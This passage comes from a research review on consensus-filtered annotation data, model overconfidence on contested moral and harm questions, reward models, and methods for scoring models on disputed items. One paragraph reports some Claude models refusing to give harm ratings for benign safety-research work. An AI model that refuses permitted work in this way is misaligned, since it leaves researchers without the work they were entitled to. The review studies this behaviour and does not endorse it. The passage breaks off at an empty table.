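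Several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, were more decisive. In ambiguous scenarios, their answers split roughly 80–20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favour the same actions. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences caused this agreement.

Later models have moved further in this direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, some slightly reworded. Most models gave firm answers to individual scenarios, and 19 of the 22 usually chose the action that kept to a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". Newer models from most developers were firmer about keeping to the rule than older ones. The comparison with 2023 is imperfect because the study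 used only scenarios in which annotators had agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. That is itself a consensus filter, and it removed dilemmas in which both actions break a rule.

A firm answer shows false confidence only if people are divided. Sauter and Schirmer therefore surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, on 20 of the scenarios. They sorted each scenario by whether people mostly kept the rule, mostly broke it or were split (between 40% and 60% on each side), then sorted the models' answers the same way. GPT-4o-mini's answers fell into the same category as people's in 13 of the 20 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did in 10. These figures are rough because only about 33 people saw each version of a scenario. With so few people, a scenario that divides the population evenly would fall outside the "split" category more than a quarter of the time.

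The researchers also changed details that tend to affect human judgment. People became 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule when the hostages were the narrator's own family, and their willingness shifted by 8 points when the scenario spelled out the benefits of breaking it. Most models reacted more to the benefits than to the family connection. Some models that matched people well on the original scenarios didn't match their reactions to these changes, so a model that predicts human judgment well in one contested case may not do so in a similar one.

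Language models have given similarly firm answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Takemoto in which larger models mostly shared people's preferences but expressed them almost without exception, while people's answers were less absolute.

These studies made models choose between two options, which may exaggerate their confidence. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let them answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people had answered the same questions, and the less they agreed, the more often the models chose that option. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the person chose a definite answer. The models were, if anything, less confident than individual people.

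Allowing a model to be undecided doesn't always help, though. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges that checked claims against evidence could report that the evidence conflicted, but they did so too rarely and gave one-sided verdicts instead. Conflicting evidence is different from conflicting values, but these judges could easily treat contested requests the same way. The evidence on false confidence is mixed, and the results seem to depend largely on the task and on which answers the researchers allow.

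### Whether people do worse too

A model's lower score on contested items doesn't necessarily show a weakness specific to models, because individual people also agree less with everyone else on those items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. An AI judge using a rating scale scored 0.63 where all five agreed and 0.34 where no answer had a majority. The corresponding figures for people were 1.00 and 0.47, so both roughly halved. With yes-or-no questions, the AI judge's score fell less, from 0.93 to 0.755.

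Newer models show the same pattern. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used written rules to classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, then compared their answers with those of 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with one another mainly on texts that had divided the researchers. When the team clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and the more capable models, so at least some of the shared difficulty came from the instructions.

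Comparing models with people only on contested items can make models look better than they are. Suppose three people split 2–1 on a yes-or-no question. Two of them chosen at random agree one time in three. A model that sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen person two times in three, and a model that sides with the dissenter agrees one time in three. Whichever answer the model gives, its agreement rate is at least as high as the people's, because the researchers chose a question on which the people disagreed.

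He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in tests of AI judges that rate code and the notes programmers write about it. To make the comparison fairer, they held out one human rater at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the rest of the panel. Across all items, the best AI judges from three earlier studies agreed with the panel less well than the held-out person did. The AI judges had seemed better than people on some contested items, but for notes about changes to a program, GPT-4's advantage shrank under the fairer comparison. When the researchers put a person in the AI judge's place for summaries of code and chose the contested items from the other raters' votes, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo.

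He and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which consistently improved on the older judges. Better general abilities may not help much with ratings that depend on taste. But none of these comparisons involved moral dilemmas or harmful requests, which people might handle better or worse than models. Russo's team and Li's team could test this by using the individual judgments they already have to check how well one person's answers match those of the rest of the group at each level of agreement.

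### What models do with a contested request

The evidence on bad conduct is the most limited. A model's verdict that an action is acceptable is weak evidence of how it would advise someone considering that action. MoralChoice and its successor don't let a model ask a question or suggest a third option, though either may be the best response to a real dilemma.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) looked at such third options by scoring compromises that people and models had proposed.

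| Criterion | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the competing values | 73.8 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| Treats them evenly | 57.3 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| Those affected would cooperate | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

The models scored higher than people on all three criteria, though only slightly higher on whether those affected would cooperate. They can evidently respond well to contested cases when asked for a compromise, but this result doesn't show whether they offer one unprompted. A balanced proposal may also be bad advice if one side of the dilemma deserves more weight.

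In PluriHarms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to rate 11.3% of the requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9%, although the task was only to give a number and the instructions explained that it was for safety research. GPT-5 and the older Claude models rated the requests without refusing. The refusals weakly suggest a different problem, that some models were too cautious about borderline requests, though refusing to rate a request isn't the same as refusing to answer it. PluriHarms can't show how often the models would be too cautious, or too helpful, with the person who typed the lock question, because it didn't test their answers.

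## Whether filtered training data causes the failures

Models often give firm answers to questions that divide people, and some teams train them on data that excludes the items annotators disagreed about. Filtering could cause this overconfidence, because a model trained on few contested requests may treat every request as clear. But the overconfidence could have another cause, in which case restoring the excluded items would do little to reduce it.

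### What filtering does to the training labels

Suppose a training set includes many requests like the lock question, and 60% of people would call each one harmful. Five annotators vote on each request. The table uses the arithmetic from the earlier worked example to show what a model would learn from 400 such requests.

| Training data | Requests left | Share of labels that say "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
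| Every vote | 400 | 60% |
| Majority label | 400 | 68% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 170 | 79% |
| All 5 agree | 35 | 88% |

A model trained only on the unanimous requests, if it matched its data perfectly, would estimate an 88% chance that a person calls such a request harmful, when the correct figure is 60%. Collapsing each request's votes into one label accounts for 8 points of the error, and deleting the split requests accounts for the other 20. Collapsing and deleting are therefore separate possible causes of the failures, and most studies test only one.

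This calculation shows how filtering could produce false confidence, but not that it does so in practice. It assumes that the model learns how confident to be from these labels alone and that the requests are similar enough for it to generalise from one to another.

### Other possible causes

Some items are hard for any annotator, human or model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared models with each of three researchers in turn, and agreement fell sharply on texts the other two had disagreed on. No training data could remove disagreement caused by an ambiguous text or a vague rule.

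A language model also learns from enormous amounts of text before anyone trains it on annotators' judgments. If most of that text takes one side of a question, the model may favour that side regardless of later training. Testing the same model before and after training on human preferences would show how much of its false confidence existed before that training.

Sampling settings matter too, since a model at a low temperature gives its most likely answer nearly every time. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, compared a small Llama model's answers to opinion questions with those of Americans in polls. The average distance between the two sets of answer shares was 0.22, where 0 would be a perfect match. Choosing a better temperature reduced it to 0.17 without further training. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11,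 but that requires knowing how people answered. Temperature can't change which answer is most likely, so it can't help much when few people chose that answer.

The method of questioning has a similar effect. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared asking models what share of annotators would choose a label with asking them ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On items that strongly divided annotators, the stated share was closer to the actual share in 98% of comparisons. Counting repeated answers may therefore cause some of the false confidence found in studies that use that method.

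Training can also reward a single answer even if nobody has filtered the data. Ni and colleagues tested this by comparing reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to develop the R1 series. The table shows how far the models' stated shares were from the human shares on strongly divided items, averaged over five datasets about hate speech, emotions and chatbot responses.

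| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 26 points | 24 points |
| Chat model, step-by-step reasoning first | 21 points | 24 points |
| Reasoning model | 25 points | 26 points |

Reasoning models came closer to the human split than chat models in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. In a sample that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models' answers usually assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way, while the chat models' answers took account of people's different backgrounds. This is some evidence that training on problems with one right answer makes models worse at recognising disagreement. However, the averages differ by only a few points, and without examples the reasoning models did slightly better than chat models that answered directly.

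All the models did badly by the simpler standard of always answering "50%". That answer would have been off by at most 17 points, because between a third and a half of the annotators had chosen the less common label on each of these items. The models had no information that the researchers had picked only divided items, but they evidently didn't identify many of them as divided.

Ni and colleagues also trained much smaller models on the label shares. One of these, ModernBERT, was off by only 16 points on average, and by 9 points on chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2 items, its estimates of how divided annotators were were almost uncorrelated with the truth (0.003), probably because it had learned to guess near the middle. Training on label shares can thus reduce false confidence without teaching a model which items are contested. Jo's fine-tuning on answer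 shares had a clearer benefit, reducing the distance to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't trained on.

Finally, the developer may want a firm answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues note that some developers choose one policy for disputed cases, such as refusing whenever any user would want a refusal. A model that follows such a policy will give the same answer every time, regardless of how divided the public is or what votes its training data contained.

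### The experiment that would isolate filtering

To isolate the effect of filtering, a team would collect five votes on each item in one large pool, then train three copies of the same model. The filtered copy would train only on items with unanimous votes. The majority-label copy would train on the majority labels for a random selection of the same size, because filtering also shrinks the dataset, and less data can hurt by itself. The every-vote copy would train on all the individual votes for that same random selection. The team would keep the training objective, number of training steps and sampling settings the same for all three.

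The test items would come from the same pool, unfiltered. Each would need about 100 votes so the team can reliably tell which items are contested. If deleting split items causes the failures, the filtered copy should do worse than the majority-label copy on contested items, but not on clear ones. If reducing the votes to a majority label causes them, the majority-label copy should do worse than the every-vote copy. If all three do equally badly, something else is the cause.

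A filtered training set takes more annotator votes to build than an unfiltered one of the same size. In the earlier 1,000-item example, a unanimity filter kept about half the items, so each kept item required about twice as many votes. A team deciding whether to filter would also want to compare copies whose training data took the same number of votes, which would let the majority-label copy train on about twice as many items.

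No published study appears to have done all of this with a language model, but several have done parts of it.

### Deleting split items

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) came closest, using a small classifier of the BERT family. Five American crowdworkers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. They were unanimous on 43% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%. The researchers built training sets of 900 tweets from each level of agreement, half of them offensive, and tested the classifiers on each level separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Guessing would score about 0.5.

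| Training tweets | Number | Tested on unanimous | Tested on 4–1 | Tested on 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

Training only on the unanimous tweets barely lowered the classifier's score on the 3–2 tweets, which was 0.552. Training on 3–2 tweets instead raised this score only to 0.567 and greatly lowered the score on unanimous tweets. The classifier that scored best on the 3–2 tweets had trained on none of them, although it had twice as much data. Removing the 3–2 tweets from the full training set of 2,700 also raised the average score from 0.745 to 0.755.

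These results count against the idea that deleting split items makes a classifier worse at predicting the majority's answer. They don't show whether deleting those items makes a classifier overconfident, because every tweet had a single majority label in both training and testing. The breakdown by level also leaves out the full training set, which would be the most direct comparison with a filtered one.

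Scores on the 3–2 tweets were bound to be low regardless of the training data. If each of these tweets splits the population 60–40, the three annotators in the majority side with the population's majority only 60% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of majority opinion would match only 60% of the labels. The classifiers' scores of 0.55 to 0.57 are close to that limit, which means that unreliable test labels account for much of the apparent failure.

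The labels on the 3–2 training tweets carried some information, though. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced them with random labels, the average score of the classifier trained on those tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505. They also re-annotated part of the test set from a 2020 competition and scored 81 of the systems other teams had entered. Those systems averaged 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on 4–1 tweets and 0.656 on 3–2 tweets, so the decline isn't specific to one team's training data.

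The nearest test with chatbots comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters for each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs. They then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement among raters. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' responses before and after training.

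| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each pair | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each pair | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each pair | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about six times as much as training only on pairs with full agreement. Ali and colleagues conclude that consensus filtering weakens alignment. But raters gave different ratings to about 85% of the pairs, partly because even a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale counted as disagreement. The full-agreement set therefore had only about 260 pairs, while the full dataset had 5,475 ratings. The researchers equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so for this comparison. Models may have improved less on the filtered data because there was so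 little of it.

Average ratings worked almost as well as all the individual ratings, even though an average doesn't show whether raters disagreed. The advantage over majority ratings may therefore come from using every rater's input rather than showing the model that people disagree. Ali and colleagues also didn't score contested prompts separately, and lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better answers to those prompts.

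In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), dropping preference pairs whose labels conflicted with a reward model's scores improved results on almost all benchmarks, but these average gains could hide a loss on contested requests.

### Collapsing votes into one label

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores of two responses, called rewards, into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

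P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. P is 50% if they are equal, 73% if r₁ is higher by 1, and 88% if r₁ is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

Majority voting gives a pair that split annotators 3–2 the same label as a pair on which they all agreed. If the training data includes every vote, the formula fits an even split best when the two rewards are equal. Keeping the votes should therefore be enough, in principle, to make a reward model less certain about split pairs.

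Training on every annotator's vote made reward models less confident in general, but not specifically where people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and on an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every vote. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on every vote. But both versions preferred one response about as strongly on split pairs as on agreed ones.

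The researchers then tried reward models that predict a range of rewards for each response. One version predicts an average reward and a variance, which measures how much people's judgments of the response differ. Another predicts how likely an annotator is to give the response each rating from 1 to 5. The table shows each model's AUROC, which measures how well the model could tell pairs with strongly opposed preferences from other pairs.

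| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | – | 0.648 |

The best new model on each dataset improved on Bradley-Terry by about 0.16, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every vote. The same votes became more useful once the model could represent disagreement, so the training objective is part of the problem. But even a score of 0.648 is far from reliable. The experiments also tested only collapsing, since no model trained on data with the split pairs removed.

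Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain the limitation. A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two rewards closer together. But two rewards may also be close because everyone finds the responses equally good. Adding a variance doesn't fully solve this. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards, the probability that people prefer the first response becomes

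P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Doubling all the rewards and all the standard deviations leaves P unchanged. Preference votes alone therefore can't determine how large the disagreement is.

The paper's remedy is to add two "anchors", which record whether each response passes a low standard and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 2 on the reward scale, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one. Its average reward must be 2, because it passes the high standard half the time. Its standard deviation must also be 2, because a normally distributed reward has an 84% chance of being above the point one standard deviation below its average, and here that point is the low standard, 0.

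Fang and colleagues tested four kinds of reward model on two general benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The table shows each kind's accuracy when built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The anchors in the last row came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger language model that rated the responses.

| Reward model | MultiPref training: RewardBench | MultiPref training: PPE-P | HelpSteer3 training: RewardBench | HelpSteer3 training: PPE-P |
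|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| With variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| With variance and anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The two Bradley-Terry rows isolate the effect of collapsing votes into majority labels fairly well, since they use the same pairs and base model. Vote shares did better in three of the four comparisons and worse in one, so collapsing did not consistently lower average accuracy. The anchors helped more, but they also gave the reward model information from a stronger AI model, which could explain much of the gain.

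Majority labels looked worse when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a small chatbot. The chatbot soon learned to exploit flaws in the majority-label model, and its responses got worse as measured by a separate, stronger reward model. The same happened with the variance model without anchors, which had trained on vote shares, so collapsing the votes into majority labels can't be the whole explanation. None of these tests scored contested requests separately.

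In earlier work on hate speech, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) compared training on majority labels with modeling each annotator. For *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on majority labels from three sets of social media posts and measured its confidence, meaning the average probability it gave the majority label during training. Confidence was lower on posts with more disagreement, and its correlation with agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.45. So even a model trained on one label per post could be less sure of the majority's answer where people disagreed. But a low probability for one label can also mean that the model was sure of the other.

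Anand and colleagues then trained a model, DisCo, to predict how each annotator would label a post. Its confidence also fell as disagreement rose, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.51, so keeping every vote didn't remove the pattern. On posts where the majority-label classifier had less than 50% confidence in the majority's label, DisCo was more confident about minority votes than about majority votes. The researchers conclude that it learned from votes that majority labels discard. But two of the datasets had only two labels, so the classifier already favoured the minority's label on these posts. Selecting them made it likely that another model would favour that label too.

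Removing careless votes first can also help a model learn more from the rest. Models trained on data cleaned with *NUTMEG* significantly outperformed models trained on ordinary aggregated labels. This result again concerns how teams combine votes, not whether they should delete items that annotators disagree on.

Researchers could use existing data to test whether deleting disputed samples causes the failures in reward models. The original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with widely spread ratings, but Zhang and colleagues have published the individual votes, including those on the missing samples. A team could train one reward model on the filtered data and another on an equally large random selection from the full data, then compare them on pairs where annotators agreed and pairs where they split. HelpSteer2 has only three to five annotators per sample, so the team would need to collect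 more votes on the test pairs. Most of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 also concerns qualities such as length and format, so testing judgments of harm would require a different dataset.

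## How to score a model on contested cases

A team that puts the lock question back into a test has to decide what counts as a good answer. Suppose 60% of people would call the question harmful, and three models respond differently. One always labels it "harmful". Another picks its label at random, with a 60% chance of "harmful". The third replies that people disagree, and explains why the question might be dangerous and why it might be innocent.

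The table shows these models' scores under five methods. The reply that people disagree counts as wrong under methods that require a label and as an estimate of 50% under methods that require a number.

| Method | Better score | Always "harmful" | "Harmful" 60% of the time | "People disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | Higher | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Distance from the label distribution | Lower | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
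| Error in predicting each annotator's answer | Lower | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Signal that the item is contested | Higher | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Share of the two views in each reply | Higher | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each model comes first under at least one method. The rankings of real systems can also change with the method. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) cites a 2023 contest to detect sexism in tweets, with six annotators per tweet. The team that ranked first when systems gave one label per tweet ranked 14th to 16th when systems gave label shares.

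### Accuracy at each level of agreement

The smallest change is to keep the majority label but report accuracy separately for unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 items:

accuracy at level k = correct answers at level k / items at level k

This rewards a model for giving the most common answer, and it reveals a drop on contested items that an overall score would hide. Bazaid and Zubiaga found such a drop in 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect judged whether it was sexist, and models made more errors on the comments where the speakers disagreed.

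A model's score may drop on split items partly because their labels are unreliable, so human scores at each agreement level help to interpret the drop. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, the AI judge scored 0.38 and people scored 0.69 on items where most but not all annotators agreed, the largest gap relative to the human score at any agreement level. Only about a quarter of the items had full agreement, so a unanimity filter would have removed the rest, including those where this gap appeared.

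Models with similar accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained for the task had fairly close overall scores. But GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged content such as religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. Reporting false alarms and misses separately would show the difference.

### Distance from the label distribution

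If p is the share of people who would say "harmful" and q is the model's share, the distance between them is

distance = |p − q|

With more than two labels, the usual version of the distance adds up the absolute differences for all labels and halves the total. A model scores better on such distances when it predicts how people divide. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, for example, used one to compare human and model verdicts on everyday dilemmas.

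In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) used two distances to score models in a contest on learning from disagreement. For categories, they added up the differences between the predicted label shares and the annotators' label shares. For rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates a request 4 out of 5 for harm, predicting 5 is one step off and predicting 1 is three steps off.

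Earlier rounds of the contest used cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped because it behaves counterintuitively. For example, if 60% of annotators chose "harmful", cross-entropy penalises a prediction of 80% more than one of 40%, although both are 20 points off. A prediction of 100% gets an infinite penalty.

A distance score can reward a model for being unsure about everything. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained small models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 votes each. Some models learned from the actual vote shares, and others from majority labels softened by the same amount for every item. On the third of test items that divided people most, the heaviest softening gave slightly lower error than the real vote shares (0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, its error was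 more than twice as high (0.265 against 0.121). A test of only contested items would have favoured the model that hedged on everything, so a distance score needs clear items too.

A model can also score well on overall distance while making large errors about groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an answer. A model that swaps the two groups gets the overall share right, at 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

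### Predicting each annotator's answer

A team that knows which votes came from the same person can test whether a model predicts that person's answers. For an item with a annotators, the error rate in LeWiDi-2025 is

error = (|t₁ − q₁| + … + |tₐ − qₐ|) / a

Here t is 1 if an annotator said "harmful" and 0 otherwise, and q is the model's prediction for that annotator. On rating scales, the organisers also divided each difference by the length of the scale.

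This method rewards a model for predicting which annotators disagree, as well as how many. In the earlier 80/20 example, a model could predict the answer of every annotator in both groups correctly. Some LeWiDi-2025 teams predicted individual answers and then added them up to get the label distribution. They couldn't have worked out individual answers from the distribution alone, because a 60/40 split doesn't show which annotators are in the 40%.

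When a model can't tell people apart, the error rate favours predicting the majority label for everyone. If 60% of people label an item harmful, predicting "harmful" for everyone gives an error of 40%, while stating a 60% probability for everyone gives an error of 48%. Squaring the difference between the prediction and each person's label before averaging fixes this. The stated 60% then scores 0.24, a stated 50% scores 0.25, and certainty scores 0.40, where lower is better.

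An average error can also hide poor predictions for people with unusual opinions. In the October 2026 study by Lowmanstone and colleagues, an algorithm's squared error rose by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others. If the squared error started at 0.05, that increase would raise the typical error from about 22 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. The study is correlational, so it can't show that unusual opinions caused the errors, but it is a good reason to report results separately for annotators who often disagree with others.

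### Choosing a jury

Predictions about individuals can also guide decisions. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. Whoever runs a forum chooses what kinds of people should be on the jury. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the moderator of a parents' forum might want eight parents on a jury of 12. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their verdicts and reports the typical result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

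The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries to judge toxic comments. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and using the juries changed 14% of the decisions. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' judgments was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

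The experiment doesn't show that the changed decisions were better. Adding dissenters to a jury may not represent them well if the system predicts dissenters' judgments poorly, as Lowmanstone and colleagues found other algorithms do.

### Detecting that an item is contested

A model may be useful if it can tell which requests divide people, even if it can't predict the exact split. One measure of disagreement is the variance p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people split evenly. A team can check whether the model's variance rises and falls with people's:

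detection = correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) across items

The ETHICS team's measure, AUROC, instead compares contested items with clear ones:

AUROC = P(uncertainty on contested item > uncertainty on clear item)

Ties count as half. Both measures reward a model for knowing when to be careful.

A detection score ignores which side has the majority. Ni and colleagues point out that a model that predicts 80% when the true share is 20% gets the variance right but the majority wrong. A model can also rank items correctly by disagreement while underestimating the disagreement on every item. For example, predictions of 10% and 20% for two items correlate perfectly with true shares of 40% and 50%.

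Researchers can't tell from a single contested item whether a model detects disagreement. The reply that people disagree gets the best signal in the table, but a model that gave this reply to every question, contested or not, would have an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing. Researchers also have to ask the random model several times, because they can't tell from one answer that it is uncertain. Five answers would include both labels 91% of the time.

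Scores also depend on how "contested" is defined. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 0.92 for all its models on a set of toxic comments. Annotators rated the comments on a five-point scale, so most comments had at least some disagreement. If 85% did, flagging every comment would also score 0.92. The models' predicted variance correlated only moderately with the variance in human ratings, at about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets, and the models had trouble separating moderate from high disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga likewise found that neither training on label shares nor predicting individual annotators' labels reliably identified contested comments.

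### Judging what the model does

None of these scores measures whether a reply would help the person who asked. A team can judge the model's conduct directly, for example by checking whether it asks whose lock it is or presents more than one view. Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures for replies that present more than one view. Coverage is the share of people's views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people hold. If a reply presents both common views of the lock question and two that nobody holds, it has 100% coverage but 50% validity.

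*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, OP-Bench. It has 60 questions and groups people who hold similar opinions on each. An AI judge predicts, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well a reply would represent each person, and the benchmark averages these predictions within each group before calculating an overall score. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which takes opinions from real discussions and has a model check which of them a reply expresses. Both benchmarks rely on AI models to recognise views that may be unfamiliar to those models.

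Standards of conduct can conflict. If a user asks how to pick a lock, a reply that only asks whose lock it is covers neither view on whether to help, although it may be the most helpful response. Covering several views also differs from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that scores for covering several views had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. The team that writes the scoring rules therefore has to decide which behaviour it wants.

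### How many votes each item needs

All these methods depend on how well a team knows what people think. If 60% of the population would say "harmful", the standard error of the share from n independent votes is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

This gives standard errors of about 22 percentage points with 5 votes, 15 with 10, 11 with 20, and 5 with 100. With 5 votes, a model that predicts exactly 60% would seem to be off by 17 points on average, and one that predicts 50% by 20 points. With 100 votes, the figures would be 4 and 10 points.

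Having many items makes up for some of this noise, especially if the team squares the distances. The expected squared distance from a share based on n votes is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n

The last term is the same for every model, so it doesn't favour any of them. Five votes per item can therefore be enough to compare models across a large test, but not to tell which items are contested. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result that, under certain assumptions, a team with a large budget comparing two systems should label more items rather than collect more votes on the same ones.

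Detecting disagreement takes more votes per item. In Kohli's data, disagreement estimated from 3 votes correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement estimated from 100, compared with 0.74 for 10 votes and 0.85 for 20. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 or fewer annotators per item are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate of polarisation, which concerns whether people form opposing camps.

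Kohli also varied the number of votes used to train models, but still tested them against many more. The table shows how much of the improvement over majority labels remained with fewer training votes. The full set was 100 votes per sentence pair and at least 58 per conversation from DICES, the safety dataset.

| Votes per training item | Sentence pairs: matching vote shares | Sentence pairs: detecting disagreement | DICES: matching vote shares | DICES: detecting disagreement |
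|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Most benchmarks collect only three to five votes per item. A team with a limited budget could collect five votes on every item and 20 or more on a random subset, then use the subset to test detection of contested items. The subset needs to be random because choosing only items that split the first five annotators would miss contested items on which those five happened to agree.

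### Predicting opinion and acting well

The main objection to scoring models against public opinion is that predicting how people split is a forecasting skill, and may be the wrong behaviour for an adviser or a safety filter. A filter that matched the public perfectly would block the lock question 60% of the time. A burglar who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting past it at least once, while an honest user who asked once would probably be refused. An adviser who gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the public, would be no more helpful.

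This is a strong objection to making a model's decisions copy the split, but a weaker one to testing whether the model knows about the split. A team can ask the model what share of people would call the question harmful and separately test how it responds to the question. A model could correctly answer "60%" and still follow a fixed policy. That estimate could help it decide when to ask for more information or refer a case to a human reviewer.

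Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how to act on those beliefs. A tool that estimates public opinion should preserve the split in opinion. A tool that helps people deliberate might give more space to neglected arguments, and a policy designed for fairness might give priority to the group it serves worst.

Their October 2026 survey sorts research on pluralistic alignment by what the model should do with disagreement and whose opinions it should reflect. A model might present a range of views, follow a particular perspective on request, or give each answer in the same proportion as people do. The table shows how often the surveyed papers tested each combination. It covers 29 papers, some counted more than once.

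| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
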